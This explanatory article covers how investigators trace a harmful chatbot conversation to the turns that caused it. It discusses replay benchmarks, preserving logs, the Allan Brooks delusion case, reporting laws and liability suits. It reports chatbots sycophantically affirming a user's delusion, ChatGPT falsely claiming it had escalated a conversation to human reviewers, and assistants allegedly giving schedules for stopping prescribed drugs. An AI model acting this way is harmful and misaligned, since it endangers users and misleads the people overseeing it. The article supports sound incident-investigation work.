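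The model then lists suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A link can mean, for example, that a later step builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error or corrects an old one. Steps whose errors were corrected or never used drop out. From the three strongest candidates left, the model chooses the earliest that introduced its own error and whose correction, it judges, would have led to the right answer.

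Finally, the model compares the chosen step with the two on either side and gives each a role:

- A *root cause* introduces the decisive error.
- *Propagation* carries an earlier error into later reasoning.
- A *symptom* reflects an existing error without much effect on what follows.
- A *contributing* step affects the run but could not have caused the failure alone.

In the medicine conversation, reply 5 would probably be the root cause and reply 3 a contributing step. Reply 7 would be propagation, because it interprets the pounding heart on the assumption that the doctor was wrong. Reply 10 would be a symptom, although it falls outside the range the model compares.

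On Who&When, the procedure found the exact step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs, each with the best of three judge models. It came within five steps in up to 53.4% of the Magentic-One runs. Leaving out the labelled links lowered exact accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These figures don't test the four roles, because Who&When labels only the decisive step.

The judge model also only predicts what a correction would have achieved. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) notes that an edited transcript can't show whether an agent would have passed an error on or recovered from it. Finding out requires continuing the run. Rafi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a failure comes from a few steps, so it would work poorly for harm that builds gradually.

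### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis by what happens when someone acts on it, and doesn't use labels. Its tasks come from the simulated back office of an online shop. In one type, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and notice a memo that changed the promised dates. A program then checks the refunds, cancellations, stock and emails against the correct result.

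The researchers wanted to exclude failures caused by bad luck. They kept a failed run only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then returned to the point before the run's first irreversible action and let the agent continue five times with nothing changed. They dropped the run if more than one of the five continuations succeeded. This left 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps.

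Thirteen models each read every failed run in full. The researchers told them that the run had failed but not why, and asked each model to name one step and one replacement action. They restored the shop to its exact state before that step by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every result matched the recording. They then carried out the replacement action and ran five continuations in which the original agent worked alone. They discarded any explanation attached to the replacement so that a model could not pass instructions to the agent. For the placebo, they returned to the same step, repeated the agent's original action and ran five more continuations.

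The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's original action at step t, a′ is the replacement, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Both sums run over five continuations, and the result is usually multiplied by 100 to give points.

In one of the 62 runs, the agent failed because its email to the customer was incomplete. These are some of the models' proposals:

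| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: pay a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

For the email, the calculation is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.80, or 80 points. The proposal for step 42 made things worse, but it was only one step away, so a benchmark that accepts near misses would have given it credit.

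The best model, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points on average, with a 95% range of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, 32.3, but rose to 47.4 when it had more room to reason. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. There were five failures that no model repaired.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the change, because the chance of recovery depends on the starting point. When the researchers restarted runs with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations from random steps succeeded, compared with only 4.5% from the steps Grok 4.7 chose.

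Always naming the last step was a poor strategy here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. But when models were free to choose and picked the last step, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly in runs that needed only one more action.

The researchers also ranked the models using the step most often chosen by the other models as the label. GPT-6 Astra came first in this ranking but eighth by causal repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Since neither ranking is precise, this is only modest evidence that the two standards reward different abilities.

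ReplayRCA covers one simulated business, and 41 of its 62 failures come from one small model. It also excludes failures that seldom recur. A harmful conversation may have been a rare outcome. If so, most placebo replays would end harmlessly, leaving little for a correction to improve.

### Why an effective repair need not be the original cause

ReplayRCA gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. The run would succeed if the agent read the policy at step 5 or entered the right amount at step 40. ReplayRCA accepts either step as the answer because its purpose is to find corrections that work, although only step 5 explains why the refund was wrong.

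In the medicine conversation, a firm statement in reply 9 that nobody should stop these tablets without consulting a doctor might prevent the schedule in nearly every replay. That would make reply 9 a good place to intervene. But by then the user had cancelled the appointment, and the belief that the doctor was wrong dated from reply 5. To show that the trouble started at reply 5, an investigator would also need to resample from just before and just after that reply.

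A step may be at fault even if repairing it doesn't fix the run, because other errors may be enough to cause the failure. In 13 of ReplayRCA's failures, the checking program found at least three kinds of error, and the models gained only 13.4 points on average. They gained 73.5 in the 12 failures with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. A repair may also fail because the replacement is bad, as with the two different orders at step 34.

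Successfully diagnosing a mistake afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have recognised it at the time. The researchers had four of the models watch the same failed runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. Each model could replace one irreversible action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6, while the other three showed no clear difference.

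### Checks for a single conversation

A benchmark measures how often a method is right in general, but an analyst with one conversation needs to test a specific finding, such as the claim that reply 5 led to the schedule.

The analyst should start with placebo replays, which run from the same point with nothing changed, because failures often disappear without any correction. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed agent runs. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the failure 68.0% of the time, and replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point reproduced it 80.8% of the time. In one set-up in *MASIF* (2026), placebo replays rescued 42.1% of failed runs. ReplayRCA could use only five continuations per diagnosis because it averaged over 62 failures. For one conversation, five edited and five placebo replays give a standard error of up to 0.32 for the difference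 between them. With 100 of each, it is at most 0.07.

The analyst should next try several replacement texts, since a single one may prevent the schedule for reasons unrelated to what it removed. The analyst should also reword reply 5 while keeping its claim that the doctor probably made a mistake. If that claim led to the schedule, the schedule should appear about as often as in the placebo replays. If it appears much less often, the wording or tone of the original reply also had an effect.

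If a judge model named the turn, a second judge from a different developer should read the conversation without seeing the first one's answer. The first judge is also worth running again, since GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when it diagnosed ReplayRCA's failures twice. Agreement between models is some evidence that a diagnosis is right. Diagnoses that named the most popular step among the other models gained 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for the rest. But models can share a bias, so the analyst should also give both judges some harmless conversations and count how often they blame a turn.

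Human reviewers should also work without knowing which turn the analysis picked, or they may look for reasons to agree with it. Luan and colleagues' three annotators practised with shared guidance and then worked independently. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. If three trained reviewers of the medicine conversation each chose a different turn, the analyst should doubt that any one turn stands out.

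The last check is to compare the conversation with ones that ended well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that one well-known list of agent failures includes a type that is also common in successful runs. Similarly, the assistant may often side with users against their doctors in conversations that end with sound advice. The analyst could look for conversations with the same model and a similar complaint, and count how many contain a reply like reply 5.

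The analyst could then insert reply 5 into one of these conversations at a similar point and continue it many times with a simulated user. If schedules become much more common than in unedited continuations, reply 5 can lead to harm outside the original conversation. If they don't, the reply may have been harmful only when combined with something else, such as the user's existing doubts about the tablets, and the analyst should name that combination in the finding.

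## Investigating an incident from its logs

Benchmarks provide complete records and a model that can still be run, but after a real incident an investigator may have only a few screenshots from a relative, and the company may soon delete its logs. The order of the work matters because some evidence disappears quickly and some steps can bias later ones.

### The order of an investigation

The first job is to preserve the evidence. The user or their family should export the whole account, not just the chat that ended badly, and keep an untouched copy. The investigator should also ask the company straight away to stop deleting its own records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Nothing in the medicine conversation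 looks like misuse, so under those retention periods a request sent two months later would probably come too late.

The investigator next builds a timeline that combines the turns from all the user's chats with outside events, such as product updates and medical appointments. Timing alone can rule out some explanations. In reply 5 the assistant says that the doctor probably made a mistake, and in message 7 the user reports two days without tablets. If the user sent message 7 an hour after reply 5, they had started skipping tablets before reply 5, so that reply can't have been the cause.

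Readers should then mark the first visible failure before anyone runs a replay, and without seeing the ending if possible, so that the results can't influence their choice.

The next step is to form hypotheses about the earlier turns. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. *System factors* come from how developers built the assistant, including its training and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term doesn't imply that the assistant has a human-like mind. Reply 7, which misreads the pounding heart, is an error of understanding. The user's one-sided account of the appointment may have contributed, as may training that rewarded agreement. All three explanations could be true, and each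 suggests a different correction.

The investigator should write down what each hypothesis predicts before testing it by replay. For example, if reply 5 was decisive, replacing it should at least halve the rate of schedules. This prevents the investigator from treating any result as confirmation.

The last step is to find out why the safeguards did not act. Companies often use safety classifiers, programs that score messages for a particular kind of problem. Perhaps no classifier checked the conversation, or one did and its score stayed below the threshold. An alert may also have reached a person who did nothing. The user's complaints to the company are also evidence, since automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3%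 of incidents.

### What a shared transcript leaves out

A transcript shows what the user and the assistant wrote, but much of what shaped the replies may be missing.

| Missing record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version for each reply | The company may have updated or switched the model partway through |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A change to it can alter the replies without leaving a trace in the chat |
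| Memory from other chats | The assistant may have used facts or claims from an earlier conversation |
| Deleted, edited or regenerated turns | The user may have seen, or the model may have read, text that is no longer there |
| Search and tool results | An error may have started in a web page or database |
| Temperature and random seed | Replays need the same settings |
| Safety-classifier records | They show what the company's systems detected at the time |

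Ezell and colleagues describe an incident in which the transcripts alone could mislead an investigator. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said the cause was a change to the system prompt. Someone with only the transcripts could have searched the earlier turns for a cause that was not there.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include the exact model version and any non-sensitive settings, such as the temperature. The logs in the report can be redacted, but developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component for a set period, and keep them longer if an investigation begins. They should also record what changed in each new version. Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a change and how staff were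 supposed to escalate a problem. Those records matter most for the question about safeguards, which investigators can't answer by replaying the conversation.

### Why the same input can give different replies

An investigator who reruns the model from a complete record may still not reproduce the harmful reply, mainly because the software draws each token at random. The investigator can repeat the draws by reusing the original random seed, the number that determines them, but small rounding differences may remain.

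A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A language model does many additions for each token, in an order that can depend on the hardware and the server's workload. The order affects rounding, so the results can differ slightly. These differences can matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In reply 5, the assistant might write that the doctor has "possibly" made a mistake instead of "probably", and the rest of the conversation can then go differently.

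Inputs that look the same may also differ. Standing instructions often contain the current date, and a web search can return different pages a week later. A company can also update a model without changing the name that users see.

Failing to reproduce a reply is not evidence that somebody tampered with the transcript, and reproducing it once does not show that the reply was typical.

### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

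The best-documented investigation of a real conversation that went wrong concerns Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times obtained an export of all his chats and published an analysis, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days and had more than 5,000 exchanges. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Brooks asked for a reality check over 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real.

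Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then studied the chats with Brooks's permission and published his findings in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* in October 2025. He applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released earlier that year as part of research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

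Those figures are good evidence that something was wrong with the conversation as a whole, but they are less useful for finding where it went wrong. The labels, like Moore and colleagues' code for positive affirmation, are too common to identify a turning point, and an overall percentage doesn't show when the flagged messages began. To find when the problem started, an investigator would have to chart the scores reply by reply and compare them with scores from long conversations that ended well.

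The flags also came from Adler's own analysis, months after the conversation, so they show what OpenAI could have detected, not what its systems recorded at the time. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety process. Landymore says OpenAI had not stated whether it used the classifiers.

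In a New York Times article quoted at length in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The most likely explanation is therefore that nobody was looking for this kind of harm, but only OpenAI's records could show whether a classifier ever scored Brooks's chats.

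### The false report of an escalation

When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later claimed that several critical flags had gone to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

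An investigator who believed the transcript might have blamed OpenAI's reviewers for ignoring an urgent alert that ChatGPT never sent. An assistant's statements about events outside the conversation need independent confirmation, as do its explanations of its own mistakes. The false claim about the alert can't have caused the delusion, which was already over, but it could easily have persuaded a less persistent user that they didn't need to contact the company.

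Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote again to say he was reporting psychological harm, and the next reply gave general advice about chatbot errors. The Times reports that a support agent eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the safeguards. These emails are evidence of how the company responded, and they aren't in the chat export.

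### What the Brooks analysis could not show

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, identified a turning point early in the conversation. Brooks had expressed doubts about how physicists model the world, and ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". After that, its tone became flattering. The drift could plausibly have started there, but Toner chose that point knowing how the conversation ended. To test whether the reply was decisive, an investigator could replace it with a more measured one and see how often simulated users still formed the same beliefs.

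In a different test, the Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from various points in the conversation and asked for the next reply. At each point, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. So a short excerpt was enough to get an encouraging reply, and the problem was not unique to ChatGPT. But the later excerpts already contained the supposed discovery, so this test can't show which earlier turn led to it.

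Gemini also helped end the delusion. When Brooks described the work to it in a new chat, it estimated a near-zero chance that the discovery was real. The Times attributes the difference to the fresh start. That is probably right, although Brooks's summary was also worded differently from the excerpts, and he may have used a different version of Gemini. A cleaner test would send the same summary to the same model twice, once in a new chat and once at the end of the long conversation.

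Other possible causes lie outside the conversation about the formula. OpenAI had released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT in April and withdrawn it within days. In February it had introduced a memory feature that draws on a user's other chats, and Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, including for advice during his divorce. Some of his friends were excited by the discovery. He also used cannabis. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript considered this significant, but Brooks disagreed.

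The April episode is an example of a cause that could not be identified from any single turn. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several training changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had combined to make the model more sycophantic. If a similar tendency remained in the version Brooks used, it affected every reply, and replacing one reply would not remove it from the others.

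### When the original model is no longer available

OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress. An investigator who replays the conversation on the newer version might therefore see it go well and learn little about what happened in May 2025.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured what happens when one model continues a conversation that another began. They tested nine models in every combination. One model wrote all the assistant's replies except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. The effect of the switch from model A to model B is

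Δ(A→B) = average score of B after A − average score of B after B

where "B after B" means that B wrote the entire conversation. There were 200 conversations for each of two tests. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how closely the words of its last answer match those of a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, and the last reply has to satisfy all of them.

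Of the 72 combinations of different models, 16 produced a significant change on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each. On Multi-IF, the changes ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The 13-point gain came when GPT-5-nano, a small model, finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun.

An investigator wants to know whether B behaves as A would have after the same conversation. The study's average CoQA scores allow that comparison.

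| First nine answers | Last answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-nano | 0.689 |
| GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.774 |

Suppose GPT-5-nano has been retired and an investigator replays its conversations on DeepSeek. The average score is 0.730, which matches neither GPT-5-nano's score nor DeepSeek's own. The replay differs from the original in two ways, since DeepSeek is a different model and is reading answers it didn't write. The passage was in the context throughout, so missing information doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking the passage again.

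A successor from the same company may not be a safer substitute. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on CoQA, but on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano scored 10.6 points higher when GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies than when GPT-5-nano had written them itself.

It would also be hard to correct for the switch. Khraishi and colleagues could explain about 70% of the variation with two numbers per model, one for how much its replies influence other models and one for how susceptible it is to theirs:

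Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the average effect, α_A is the influence of A, β_B is the susceptibility of B, and ε is the residual. The correlation between the two tests was about 0.6 for influence but only about 0.2 for susceptibility. A model's susceptibility on reading questions is therefore a weak predictor of how it would respond to a user who distrusts their doctor.

A replay on a successor is therefore weak evidence. If the successor never produces the schedule, the original might still have done so regularly. If it does produce the schedule, and replacing reply 5 prevents it, the investigator has learned that reply 5 can influence some models. Repeating the result on several models would strengthen the case but would not replace a test on the original. In a study that 404 Media reported on in April 2026, five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, differed in how risky their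 replies were to a simulated user who showed signs of delusion.

Access to the right model may not be enough either. Researchers usually reach models through an *API*, a connection for software developers, while most people use an app with its own instructions and features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two because tests almost never use the apps. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies give investigators of serious incidents secure access to the same model version in the same software environment. Companies would then have to keep the weights of retired models and the software that ran them.

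A switch between models mid-conversation can also be part of the incident. Companies switch models because of upgrades, or when an overloaded service sends requests elsewhere. Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model wrote each turn and watching the first replies after a switch. Without that log, an investigator could mistake a change of model for gradual drift.

### What reporting laws require

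Laws on incident reporting could force companies to keep and share some of this evidence, but most ask for little about causes.

| Law | Events it covers | Deadline | Causes and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes |
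| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reason the event qualifies and a short description |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | The same as in California |

The EU definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so a stroke after the user stopped the tablets could count. However, Article 73 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a general chatbot may not be one. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An investigator therefore has to check which date applies to a given product.

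The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice came closest to requiring the kind of analysis described here. Companies that signed the code would report the chain of events that led to the incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and include a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information it should use.

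California's law took effect in January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event it covers: physical harm after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, physical harm from loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither Brooks's experience nor the medicine conversation fits any of these.

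New York adopted the same definition. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before the final amendments, Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that the 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The insurance publisher IRMI's list of what a report must contain includes neither a transcript nor a causal analysis. Members of the public will also be able to submit reports.

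Another unsolved problem Sidhu and colleagues identify is deciding when an incident begins and ends. For a harmful conversation, the answer depends on the analysis. Brooks's case could be one incident lasting 21 days or a series of smaller ones, and an investigator has to decide which early turns mattered before setting its starting point.

Public databases rarely include full logs, because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents. It labels the agent's causal role and allows for missing information, so a reader can distinguish an unknown cause from one that investigators have ruled out.

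### Who controls the logs

The company that runs an assistant usually holds the fullest record of an incident and may also be at fault. A Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Brooks could start an independent investigation only because he had his own export and was willing to share it, but he could not export OpenAI's classifier records.

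Keeping more logs would help investigators but would also expose more private conversations. Removing names only partly solves this, since the details of a long chat can identify someone. One person's consent also doesn't cover everyone else in the transcript. Brooks, for example, had told ChatGPT about his divorce and his sons. An investigator who shares such chats should remove passages about other people unless those passages are relevant to what happened.

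Such records can be put up for sale when a company fails, as happened with Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Users may talk to a character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. After filing for bankruptcy in October 2026, the company included the chats in what it offered for sale. They included those of 2.1 million minors, as Constantin reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

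Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. They said the company had promised users it would never sell their data, and asked the bankruptcy court to change the terms of the auction due on 1 December. Constantin adds that the only disclosed bidder had existed for just a day when it was selected.

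Keeping children's conversations from a buyer would protect their privacy, but it would not settle what happens to the records. Parents alleged that the company's chatbots encouraged minors to discuss self-harm, and investigating such a claim may require the full conversation, the model version and safety records. If the company deletes everything, that evidence could be lost. A court could instead have an independent custodian keep a sealed copy for a limited time and release a child's chats only for an investigation that the child or their family has agreed to.

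## Using the analysis to decide liability

Suppose the user in the medicine conversation follows the schedule from reply 10, has a stroke, and sues the company that made the assistant. The user has to prove that something the company did wrong, such as a defective design or a careless choice, caused the assistant's replies, and that those replies caused the stroke.

An investigator can run the model again, so replays can provide evidence about how the company's conduct led to the replies. The user's decisions can't be rerun, so determining whether the replies led to the stroke requires other evidence, such as pharmacy records, the date of the last tablet, medical opinion and what the user had told friends before reading the schedule. A simulated user can't replace this evidence, because it can predict what a person might type but not whether they would have taken their tablets.

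The claim fails unless the design flaw produced the schedule and the schedule caused the stroke. If each link were 70% likely and the two were independent, the chance that both held would be 49%. An expert who proves only the first link has therefore not shown that the flaw caused the stroke.

### The legal tests for causation

Conduct is a *but-for cause* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that this is more likely than not.

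Replay rates can be turned into a probability of this kind. In the edited replays described earlier, 65 of 100 placebo replays ended in a schedule, compared with 30 of 100 when "Acknowledged" replaced reply 5. At most 30 of the 65 schedules would have appeared anyway, so at least 35 of them depended on reply 5:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.54

Here p₁ is the rate with the reply and p₀ the rate without it. The result is just over one half, which seems to meet the standard. The investigator would need many more than 100 replays of each kind to be sure, because with 100 the 95% range for this minimum runs from about 36% to 67%. Some American courts reason similarly about drugs and chemicals, and look for studies in which exposure more than doubled the risk.

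California juries usually decide whether the conduct was a *substantial factor*, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct normally fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it, but courts make an exception when there were two causes and either would have been enough alone. The exception matters if, for example, a friend had also persuaded the user to stop the tablets. It matters less for replies 5 and 7, because the same company is responsible for both and can't use one to excuse the other.

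*Foreseeability* limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable company could have predicted. A stroke after someone stops taking blood pressure tablets is easy to predict, but other cases are harder. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

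An *intervening cause* is a later event that also contributes to the injury, such as the user's decision to follow the schedule. It relieves the company of liability only if it was sufficiently unforeseeable or extraordinary, and following advice the user asked for is neither. Suicide is more contested, because courts have often, though not always, treated it as the person's own independent act. In California, the company can't claim that the assistant's reply was the intervening cause, because a state law in force since January 2026 bars it from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation on other grounds.

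### Why a decisive turn may not be a wrongful one

Suppose that reply 1 accurately mentions that the tablets can cause tiredness, and that replays without this sentence rarely end in a schedule. The sentence would then be decisive, but telling a patient about a real side effect is not wrong. Reply 3 was a lapse, but it had little effect on the ending in the earlier examples.

A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, while a product defect claim requires proof that the product was unsafe in a way the law recognises. In California, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Good evidence of causation can be especially useful to a claimant under the risk-benefit test, because once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that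 the benefits outweighed the risks.

Both kinds of claim concern the company's choices, but editing reply 5 tests only the effect of that reply. To test the effect of a missing safeguard, the investigator should replay the conversation with the assistant as the company released it and again with the safeguard added, then compare the results.

A company might have considered and rejected a rule against its AI giving anyone a schedule for stopping a prescribed medicine without a doctor. If schedules appear in 65 of 100 replays of the conversation without the rule and in 5 of 100 with it, the chance that the rule would have prevented the recorded schedule is at least (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 92%. The company could be liable on this evidence even if no single turn was decisive, as when many flattering replies wear down a user's caution.

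This approach fits how American courts have begun to treat software. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that courts ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. They can then examine the feature's warnings, default settings and safeguards, and whether a safer design was available.

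The replay test would not work for some safeguards. If a safeguard ends the conversation after message 7, no replay can contain a schedule, but the user might have opened a new chat or asked another company's assistant. Whether the safeguard would have prevented the stroke then depends entirely on what the user would have done.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents.

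Much of the parents' case concerns a missing safeguard and doesn't depend on identifying one decisive reply. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. The parents want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

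In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the full transcript showed ChatGPT directing Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had bypassed its safety measures in breach of OpenAI's terms. These are also allegations. The claim about earlier risk factors challenges but-for causation, and the claim about the safety measures blames the user's own conduct.

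Both descriptions of the transcript could be accurate, since an assistant can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. Counting flagged messages or referrals shows how often each occurred but not what effect it had. Replaying the conversation with the proposed safeguard could show roughly how often the disputed replies would still have appeared, but not what Adam would have done.

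### Two cases from 2026

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drug use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the parents' allegation that it "actively recommended" a mixture of substances on the day of the overdose. Their central argument, as summarised in Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*, is the but-for claim that Nelson would be alive without the advice.

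The parents allege in their complaint that the AI went from refusing to giving advice because of the launch of the GPT-4o model and new rules for its behaviour (PPC Land, 2026). If they are right, the main cause was the company's change to the model, and a search through the earlier turns could miss it. An investigator could test the claim by sending the same conversation to the versions before and after the change. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, before the parents sued, so the test would require a preserved copy.

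A suit filed in October 2026 closely resembles the medicine conversation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. They say she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. Replays might show what led ChatGPT to produce the schedule. Doctors would have to address whether the reduction caused her death, and the parents would need other evidence that she would not have stopped the drug anyway.

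### Where the lawsuits stand

No court is known to have received replay or attribution evidence about a chatbot conversation. The cases most likely to produce it are still at an early stage.

In February 2026, a judge grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine's case, which he had opposed including, and that of Allan Brooks, whose three-week delusion Adler studied. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was appointed. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July, and that lawyers expected 50 or more, with litigation that could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that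 in August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side.

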